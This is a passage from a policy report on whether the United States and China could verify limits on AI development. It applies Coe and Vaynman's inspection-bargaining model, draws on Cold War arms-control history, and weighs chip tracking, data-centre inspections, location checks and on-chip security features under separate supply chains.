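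The model treats the two states as identical, although the United States has more advanced chips and China may value catching up more than the United States values staying ahead. It has a single round, whereas real governments can punish cheating later if they detect it. It also assumes that trade is harmless, when a chip sold for profit may strengthen the buyer's army. It keeps *r* fixed, though each new control or hostile speech might increase it. Nobody has measured *r* for either government, so the thresholds show only the direction of the effect.

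The competition also has only two players. The political scientist Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation most between two states, and matters less as the number of important states grows. With many suppliers, a state that refused a profitable deal would fall behind others that accepted it. If bifurcation leaves only two important blocs, it could make relative gains harder to ignore even if nobody's attitude changes. States that hedge between the blocs work against this tendency if they are strong enough for Washington and Beijing to worry about losing them.

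The example also covers only limits on development. A hotline that gives each side the same benefit *b* is worth *b*(1 − *r*) to each, which is positive whenever *r* is below 1, and neither side has to give up its chance of winning the race. Governments that distrust each other too much to cap training could still gain from warning each other about accidents.

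## When rivals can accept inspection

Two governments that both prefer restraint still need to check that the other is practising it. Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough evidence. When they do not, each side has to let the other's inspectors into its facilities, where they may learn much more than they came to check. Whether AI rivals can accept this depends on how much the inspectors need to see and how much harm they could do with what they learn.

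### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, and two states could in principle negotiate the result a race would produce and save the money. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is fear of cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) say they think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can admit more inspectors, and with good enough monitoring neither side has to trust the other. They therefore ask why states so often refuse the monitoring.

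Rivals considering inspection face a transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also see how its defences work, which would help in an attack. A deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman model this as bargaining between a state that could arm and a state that watches it. In each period, the watching state offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. If the arming state accepts, it then decides whether to work secretly on a new weapon. Success becomes known at once and lets the arming state demand better terms. The watching state might notice work that has not yet succeeded. It can also stop bargaining and attack, or begin an arms race of its own. The model treats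 both responses alike, as costly ways to preserve the watching state's relative power.

### Deals without inspections

Suppose first that the watching state relies on national technical means and spies. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight both states give to the next period compared with the present one | 0.95 |
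| λ | Chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | Surplus, or what the two states together gain from having a deal | 2 |
| k | Cost to the arming state of one period of secret work | 0.1 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapon | W − V = 8 |
| V | What it can expect if the deal collapses before then | |

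The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted chance of winning the prize (W − V) minus the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty. The arming state can lose a reward worth at most S if its work succeeds and becomes known, or if the watching state catches it earlier.

In the example, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.1, or 0.66. The penalty is 0.95 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ. Cheating stops paying once τ reaches about 0.27, so the watching state must have a little more than a one-in-four chance of noticing each period of secret work. If the prize rises from 8 to 12, the temptation becomes 1.04 and the required chance rises to about 0.50. (These values are illustrative. In the full model, S and the prize depend on the other quantities, so the example shows only how the inequality behaves.)

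The amount of monitoring a treaty needs depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a secret bomb changes the balance of power less when both sides already have many. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because they are large and look unlike anything civilian.

The United States and China could both cheat on an AI agreement. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can arm, so the same surplus has to give both a reason to comply. If the example's values apply to each side, each needs about a 66% chance of catching the other, up from 27%. But if one side is so open that its rival has a 90% chance of catching it, that side needs only about a 51% chance of catching the rival, because more of the surplus can go to the side that is harder to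 watch. American openness could therefore help an agreement with a more secretive China.

### Deals with inspections

If satellites and spies are not enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. This raises τ, and the first inequality has to hold at the new value. A second condition keeps the inspected state safe:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here Wₒ is what the inspecting state would get if it used its new knowledge to attack or to build up its own forces. The terms with k, W and V give what the inspected state could expect if it threw the inspectors out and armed openly. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. The right side is the total value of all periods (20 in the example). If breaking the deal is worth more to the two states than everything they have to share, no offer can keep both of them in it.

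Given the definition of S, this limits how much inspection may reveal. The inspecting state's gain from exploiting its knowledge, compared with having no deal, can be at most S + k/δ − λ(W − V). In the example that is 2 + 0.11 − 0.8, or about 1.3. When the prize rises to 12, the limit falls to about 0.9. With a more valuable prize, then, inspectors have to find out more, but the inspected state can safely show them less.

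Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and even with imperfect monitoring. Deep distrust between two blocs therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement. But their proof assumes that each period is short and that little arming can happen before the other side responds. Missile programmes usually fit that assumption, but AI might not. If automated research produced the sudden jump in ability that proponents of the dominance doctrine expect, one side might finish the winning system before the other could react, and even perfect inspection would then be of little use.

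### Iraq and the interwar navies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were big enough to conceal forbidden work, so inspectors who checked either would have learned how to get to him. Washington was encouraging coups at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

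Between the world wars, Britain, the United States, Japan and other powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so governments could monitor construction through spies and newspapers. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have solved this. Allied officials had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted that the system had worked. Britain refused inspections for itself because they would have exposed how few munitions it had. Its naval minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend the French.

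Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these two settings and the Cold War account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not that the trade-off caused the spending. A government that does not want a treaty can also claim to fear spies. The British evidence is stronger than most here because it comes from confidential cabinet papers, in which ministers had little reason to pretend.

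### AI among dual-use technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) measure them on two scales in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets an inspector might uncover. Vaynman and Volpe identified 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves and, because some changed over time, studied them as 29 cases.

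| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States accepted intrusive but narrow inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

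Arms control can be possible even when military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, as the nuclear case shows. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside civilian facilities. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use those inspectors for industrial espionage. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and inspections could also reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

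Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. They judge distinguishability by what a technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where users deploy it and how quickly they can convert it between civilian and military use. A military model may start as the same file as a civilian one, on the same chips, and further training may adapt it quickly. Integration depends on how many tasks a technology performs and how little each additional use costs. AI already has uses from logistics to medical research, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. To learn whether a system was military, inspectors might need to examine its inner workings, which could also expose other weapons and valuable commercial products.

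This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded anything that only enables or improves other weapons, which is arguably what AI does. They also put AI in one category, although its parts differ. Large data centres are easier to find than model files, but an observer still could not tell whether a data centre was training AI for weapons.

A treaty could avoid that problem by capping all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option that the interwar powers did not take, which was to ban the production of all mechanised vehicles. Nobody would have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but every economy would have lost the use of both. A cap on training would be less drastic if it affected only the largest models, but developers would still lose their most profitable products, and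 inspectors would still enter buildings full of other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Rules on use may be easier to check than limits on development, because an attack on a power grid may be visible even when the software behind it is not. But a state would usually discover a violation only after the damage was done. States can also sign a ban that they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while belonging to it. When other states wanted routine inspections in the 1990s, the United States declined, mainly to protect its own biodefence work.

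### Arms control between separate industries

The Cold War is the best test of whether two powers with separate industries can limit their weapons. American and Soviet missiles came from different designers and factories. From about 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies ran a technology embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which listed goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. In 1987 US officials were furious to learn that companies in Japan and Norway had broken the embargo by supplying the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The superpowers still signed the INF Treaty that December.

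The United States and the Soviet Union had already concluded two agreements in 1972, while the embargo was in force. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. Separation therefore did not prevent arms control. It may have made it harder, but this is difficult to judge without a pair of superpowers with shared industries to compare. But the embargo lasted throughout these negotiations, so it cannot easily explain why some succeeded and others failed.

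#### SALT and the ABM Treaty

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans were privately relieved because they did not want Soviet inspectors learning about their warheads either. In its appendix, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* adds that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. A public offer of inspections is therefore weak evidence that a government wants them.

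SALT I needed no inspections, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites. These could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the rockets. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet launch sites, but the space programme and the military were using the same rockets and pads. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and missiles had moved into hardened silos, so analysts could tell them apart. Both changes probably helped, since better satellites would have been less useful if the two kinds of rocket had still looked alike.

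The ABM Treaty limited equally visible objects, because missile defence depended on enormous radars. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and American satellites found it in 1983. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that this and other Soviet violations did not stop the two governments from negotiating the INF Treaty. The ABM Treaty also created a standing commission where they could raise complaints without abandoning the agreement. Moscow addressed the violations in 1989.

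#### The INF inspections

Satellites could not reliably track the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty banned, because the missiles moved on trucks and could travel at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories working on radar and stealth aircraft. Critics inside the government called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a breakfast-cereal plant. The CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

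The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made the permitted SS-25 missile as well as the banned SS-20. The two missiles had identical first stages, and opening every canister would have revealed too much about the SS-25. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured only the second stage, which differed in size between the two. Each side could station inspectors at one of the other's production sites for up to 13 years, after which the two governments would rely on their own intelligence. Both accepted that some cheating might escape notice, but Soviet officials still examined the scanner closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

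Soviet opinion about secrecy had also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see the disorder in Soviet divisions in Europe. Political leaders overruled him, having concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without much affecting the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman add that outside scrutiny may even have helped Mikhail Gorbachev control his own military. How much a state can safely reveal is partly a judgement by its leaders, and they can revise it without any change in technology. Egel and Vaynman stress that the INF negotiations took place in a tense period, so good relations were not a precondition either.

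#### Anti-satellite weapons

The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and American negotiators could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspecting spacecraft before launch might have helped, but both countries' armed forces and many businesses had come to depend on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that such inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing sensitive information.

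In June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II on long-range missiles. Their industries were equally separate and their political relationship was the same in both negotiations, so the difference between the two technologies better explains why only the missile talks produced a treaty. AI resembles satellites more than missiles, because its civilian and military versions use the same parts and much of the economy depends on it.

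#### What carries over to AI

Some methods from the Cold War could still work. Negotiators can limit whatever is easiest to see, as they did with launchers and could now do with large data centres. Inspectors may also be able to use a sensor that checks one thing without revealing everything else. But the scanner used under the INF Treaty could rely on a difference in size between missiles, and forbidden computations leave no such physical trace.

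Soviet and American missiles belonged to their governments, whereas private companies own most AI data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian companies that play no part in national security. Many data centres may have fit that description a few years ago, but leading AI developers now work with armed forces and spy agencies, and may serve them from the same buildings as their civilian customers.

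The Soviet Union did not need American components to build its missiles, and an inspector watching a factory gate learned little that would help CoCom enforce the Western embargo on technology exports. An inspector in a Chinese data centre, however, would see the goods that American export controls are meant to keep out of China.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep these limits in place, but Donald Trump refused, calling the treaty badly negotiated and saying Russia was violating it.

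Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia ended New START inspections and halted required data exchanges in 2023, although both governments said they were still observing the treaty's limits. If they were, the treaty was close to a deal without inspections for its last three years. Satellites could still monitor silos and submarine ports but could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

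The treaty expired even though missiles were no harder to count than before. Washington's main complaint was that it left out China, which has about 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026), considered real arms control impossible without China. Beijing refused to join until the United States and Russia, which have larger arsenals, made deep cuts. Russia replied that any wider treaty should include Britain and France. Washington and Moscow each wanted the other's partners counted. The same dispute could easily arise over AI if American companies had data centres in the Gulf or Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia.

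*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to New START. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the talks had still not begun in late September.

The case fits an objection to Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on monitoring. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the technical details of a deal matter only once governments want one, and that today's great powers do not. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Cold War leaders into negotiating, and nothing comparable has happened since. Governments also fear that a rival will demand something in return for cooperating. Weisiger sees this even in China's use of its hotline with Washington, because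 the more the Americans care about the hotline, the stronger the signal Beijing can send by not answering.

His argument partly fits the model, because leaders who see little danger in an arms race will think the surplus S is small. But the model assumes that both sides know the size of the surplus and will strike any deal that benefits them. It also has only two states, so it cannot represent a treaty that fails over a third state. The inequalities are most useful for finding agreements that would not survive even if both governments wanted them.

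### How separation changes the conditions

Separation into technology blocs could change almost every term in Coe and Vaynman's inequalities. The table shows how much the required detection chance, 0.27 in the original example, shifts when one value changes. The size of each change in value is arbitrary because nobody has estimated these terms for AI.

| Term | Possible effect of separation | Changed value | Detection chance needed |
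|---|---|---|---|
| Prize, W − V | Rises if only the leader's bloc can use the best AI | 8 to 12 | 0.50 |
| Surplus, S | Falls if the rivals have less trade to lose in a conflict | 2 to 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Chance of secret success, λ | Falls while China is short of advanced chips | 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance of secret success, λ | Rises as China's own chip industry improves | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Cost of secret work, k | Rises while chips are scarce in China | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.22 |

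The split into rival blocs probably makes being ahead in AI more valuable. In a shared market, a country that falls behind can buy or rent much of what the leader has built. If the blocs stop selling to each other, being second becomes worse and secretly getting ahead becomes more attractive. Open models reduce this effect as long as both sides keep publishing them. Race rhetoric may also make political leaders overestimate the value of being ahead.

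The surplus could rise or fall. It includes the losses that both states avoid by not fighting or racing, and those losses are smaller when the two trade less. But separate industries make an AI race more expensive, since each side has to pay for its own chips and factories, so a deal that stopped the race would save more. The table shows a fall on the assumption that lost trade matters more, which seems likelier for a serious conflict than for an expensive but peaceful race.

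American chip controls currently help with two of the terms. A Chinese developer with few advanced processors would find a large secret training run slow and expensive, so the United States would need less monitoring to deter one. This advantage should fade as Chinese factories improve. Beijing also has little reason to sign now, because a limit could lock in the American lead. The Soviet Union had the same objection to the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons, and it accepted SALT I only after it had largely caught up. The period in which an AI limit is easiest to police may therefore end before China is willing to accept one.

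Separation probably does the most damage by raising Wₒ, the value of what inspectors learn. In a Chinese data centre, American inspectors could see how well Huawei's processors worked, how many SMIC could supply and whether any banned Nvidia chips had arrived. Washington could use this to tighten its export controls. China would therefore have reason to keep inspectors out even if it was obeying the treaty, much as Iraq did while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn how to connect large numbers of advanced chips, which is part of what the controls are meant to keep from them. If both countries bought the same equipment on an open market, inspectors would learn less of value.

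A treaty could forbid governments from using inspection findings to enforce export controls, but neither government could easily tell whether the other had obeyed. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a site complied would be better. Coe and Vaynman note that this could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether, provided both sides trust the inspectors to report violations and protect secrets. The split into rival blocs leaves fewer countries that both sides would trust. States that hedge between the blocs, such as India and Brazil, might be acceptable to both, but they would need experts who do not depend on either power's suppliers.

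The remaining term is τ, the chance of detecting secret work without inspections. Companies and researchers learn a lot about each other through ordinary business, and governments can learn from them. Cutting those ties removes some of that information, so each side would have to rely more on spies and satellites or ask for more intrusive inspections. Separation would also make inspections more dangerous to accept.

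## How separate chip supply chains change verification

Researchers designed most methods for checking limits on AI when nearly all advanced chips came from a few suppliers outside China. Those suppliers know how many chips they made and who bought them. As China produces more of its own chips, foreign governments lose this source of information. Any security features in those chips also come from the country being checked.

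The table compares the main verification methods in the two most detailed studies, one by Baker and colleagues and the other by Scher and Thiergart. Neither study sorts the methods by how much they depend on a common supplier, so the last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Effect of two supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chips missing from declared sites | Partly usable now | Much weaker without shared suppliers |
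| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Usable now, given access | Works for any chip |
| Security features inside chips | What a chip ran, and roughly where | Common, but easy to hack | Each side must trust the rival's chips |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs new hardware | Works if both sides vet the devices |
| Power and other sensors | Computing that the declared work cannot explain | Needs research | Works, with separate calibration for each chip |
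| Rerunning declared work | False reports about training or use | Needs secure facilities | Harder, because the verifier needs matching chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Usable soon | Works, but fewer outsiders know anything |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use | Works, with fewer commercial sources |

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because hidden sites are hard to find and few factories can make the chips. Verifiers would first count the chips at declared sites or at the factories, then use cameras or features built into the chips to check that they had not been moved.

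Public records already link most frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an inventory by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, with no known owner. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of them to specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones.

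Such errors could hide enough chips for a large training run. Suppose a country has a million H100-class chips and the verifier's count could be wrong by 10%, so that 100,000 chips might be missing unnoticed. At 40% use, each chip would perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed in the first section, and together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹. They could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the highest limit among the proposals in the first section, in about 145 days.

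| Error in the count | Chips that could be missing | Time to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 145 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 289 days |
| 2% | 20,000 | About 2 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 4 years |

With a 2% error, a cheat would need two years, which gives spies and whistleblowers much longer to notice. But the acceptable error shrinks as the stock grows. If the country had five million chips, a 2% error would again hide 100,000. These are worst cases because they assume that one project controls all the missing chips. A site with 100,000 of them would also draw about 100 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal.

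Sales records from shared suppliers make chip counts more accurate because several companies track the same chip separately. TSMC records how many processors it made, the memory companies record how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory they shipped, and Nvidia records what it sold. An H100 uses five stacks, so a million H100s need five million stacks. If the memory companies had shipped 5.5 million stacks for that model, a verifier would ask what happened to the other 500,000, which are enough for 100,000 more chips. To hide those chips, a government would need companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to falsify their records so that they matched.

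The records become less useful after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia's chips reach some customers through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers. Buyers can forge documents or hide behind shell companies, so Avellar and Grunewald expect paper trails to catch only cheats of low to moderate skill.

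China could in principle use the same records to check American declarations, since American companies also depend on TSMC and the Korean memory makers. But China would need the right to see the records and a reason to trust companies whose governments depend on the United States for their security.

A Chinese processor can go from Huawei's designers to SMIC's factory to a Chinese data centre without any foreign company recording it. Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking is feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips, which they do not expect to change in the next few years. SMIC is already a partial exception. They also do not discuss how the United States and China would check each other's domestic monitoring.

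Inspectors at SMIC could count the silicon wafers going through the factory, but to work out how many usable chips it makes, they would also need to know what share of the chips on each wafer work. Suppose a factory makes two million AI chips a year, and inspectors know only that between 45% and 55% of them work. The number of working chips could be anywhere from 900,000 to 1.1 million, so an estimate of one million could be off by 10% even with a perfect count of the wafers. The true share is a commercial secret, and SMIC's reliance on older equipment makes it hard for outsiders to estimate.

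Packaging plants would be a better place to count chips, because manufacturers have discarded most of the faulty ones by that stage. Inspectors could mark each finished processor there and follow a random sample to its data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy to track samples until their owners destroy them. Chips made before the agreement would still be a problem, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on known factories.

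Foreign equipment makers could provide another check, because records of the machines they sell to China would help verifiers estimate the most that Chinese factories could produce. ASML still sells older machines to China, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the country will account for about 20% of the company's revenue in 2026. These sales may soon end. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the proposed Match Act would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. That would slow Chinese production at first, but as Chinese toolmakers replaced foreign ones, verifiers would know less about how much the factories could produce.

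### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can visit a data centre and check the chips' serial numbers against a list. This works equally well for Nvidia and Huawei processors if the host government grants access. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive.

A 2026 American indictment shows how an operator might fool inspectors. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas bearing labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff members' credentials and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to have a running chip identify itself with a cryptographic key, but then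 the inspector has to trust whoever put the key there.

Video inspections would cost less and expose less of the building. Operators could replace the live video with a computer-generated one, so an inspector might ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also propose choosing chips at random by serial number and giving their owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy or consulate. The extra work would be small, since one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its Nvidia processors each year because of faults. China would be very unlikely to deliver Huawei chips to an American embassy, but both powers might accept an office run by a third country.

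These methods cover only sites that inspectors know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities. AI inspectors would likewise need production records and intelligence to decide where to look.

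Inspectors could also limit what a data centre can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from chatbot users, but not the huge volumes of data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment and keep watching it, but they would not need to read any code. Because the limit is on connections between chips, it could apply in both countries whatever processors they used.

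### Checking a chip's location remotely

The main American effort to track chips is meant to support export controls, not a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these controls rely on officials being able to tell who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has passed through a third country, but provide no way to find out. Location checks would provide some of this information.

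Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. In a delay-based check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 km away, so a chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because an indirect route or a busy network could also cause it.

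The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

A smuggler could still evade the location check in several ways. The check does not work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. A fast private cable can make the chip seem closer than it is if the verifier has assumed ordinary internet speeds, and someone who took over one of the servers could falsify the measurements. Scher and Thiergart worry most about the chip's secret key, since anyone who extracted it could impersonate the chip from another location.

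The danger that two chips share a key is greater with separate supply chains. The United States can trust Nvidia to give each chip a different key, but it would have to take Huawei's word that it had done the same. If Huawei secretly put one key into two chips, the first could reply from a declared data centre while the second trained models elsewhere. Location checks could therefore work well on Nvidia's exports but give the United States little help in finding Chinese-made chips.

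### The dispute over backdoors in Nvidia's chips

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require these checks, by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

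Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional summary saying that the Commerce Department must put location verification in place and manufacturers must report credible signs of smuggling. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the committee's version does not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown and accepts some existing business practices as security measures. Both accounts could be accurate if the act requires companies to verify locations but lets them choose the method. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording that requires only "feasible and appropriate" techniques. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, described it more simply as tagging every chip that leaves the United States.

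The Chinese government objected to such features long before the act reached this stage. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced it would resume selling its H20 chip in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways to bypass its normal protections. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

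A simple location check measures a delay and gives nobody access to the owner's data, so it is not a backdoor. But whoever can install the software for such a check may be able to install other software, and American law could compel Nvidia to do so. China therefore has a reason to be suspicious even if the H20 contained nothing improper. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips at the time, so the accusation is weak evidence of what its engineers had found.

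Nvidia now faces suspicion in both the United States and China. The Korea Times reports that in November 2026 American politicians used allegations of Chinese espionage involving the company to press for the new export bills. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the allegations unfounded. If neither government trusts Nvidia, its records and chips will be less useful as neutral evidence, even while both countries continue to buy from it.

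### Security features inside the chips

A chip could report more than its location. Baker and colleagues describe two existing security features that could reveal how a developer used it. The first, secure boot, prevents a chip from running system software that its manufacturer has not approved. The second, Confidential Computing, is the technology behind the trusted execution environments described in the first section. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

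With both features, a chip could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a particular model. The verifier would check the certificates against the rules and look for gaps in the record. This would give the most direct view of a chip's work. A more drastic version would make chips stop working unless they regularly received a digital licence, so even a hidden data centre would soon become useless.

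If chips needed licences from the verifier to keep running, the verifier could shut them down by withholding the licences, which is close to the kill switch that China fears. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown could reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder design in which the inspected country's own chips issue the licences, so the verifier would learn how many chips were running but could not turn them off.

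These protections are still too weak for a treaty. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers can often repair flaws in software, but flaws in the silicon require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

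Separate chip supply chains make verification harder for both China and the United States. If China used Nvidia chips, American verifiers could trust the manufacturer, although China might not. If each country used its own chips, each verifier would depend on certificates from hardware that companies in the rival country had designed and perhaps altered. The verifier could ask for the full design, then take apart a random sample of chips and compare their circuits with the design under a microscope. But the manufacturer would have to reveal valuable secrets, and nobody can yet check such complex chips reliably.

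### Devices that both sides could trust

The alternative is to attach separate monitoring devices to ordinary AI chips. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which the verifier could compare with the declared work. Sensors would measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. If a data centre used much more power than its declared training run needed, it might be running something else.

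Monitoring devices could also contain backdoors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two countries agree on one simple, public design, watch its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take some apart. The inspected country would keep the devices off the internet so they could not send secrets or receive hostile commands. The verifier would put them in enclosures that reveal tampering.

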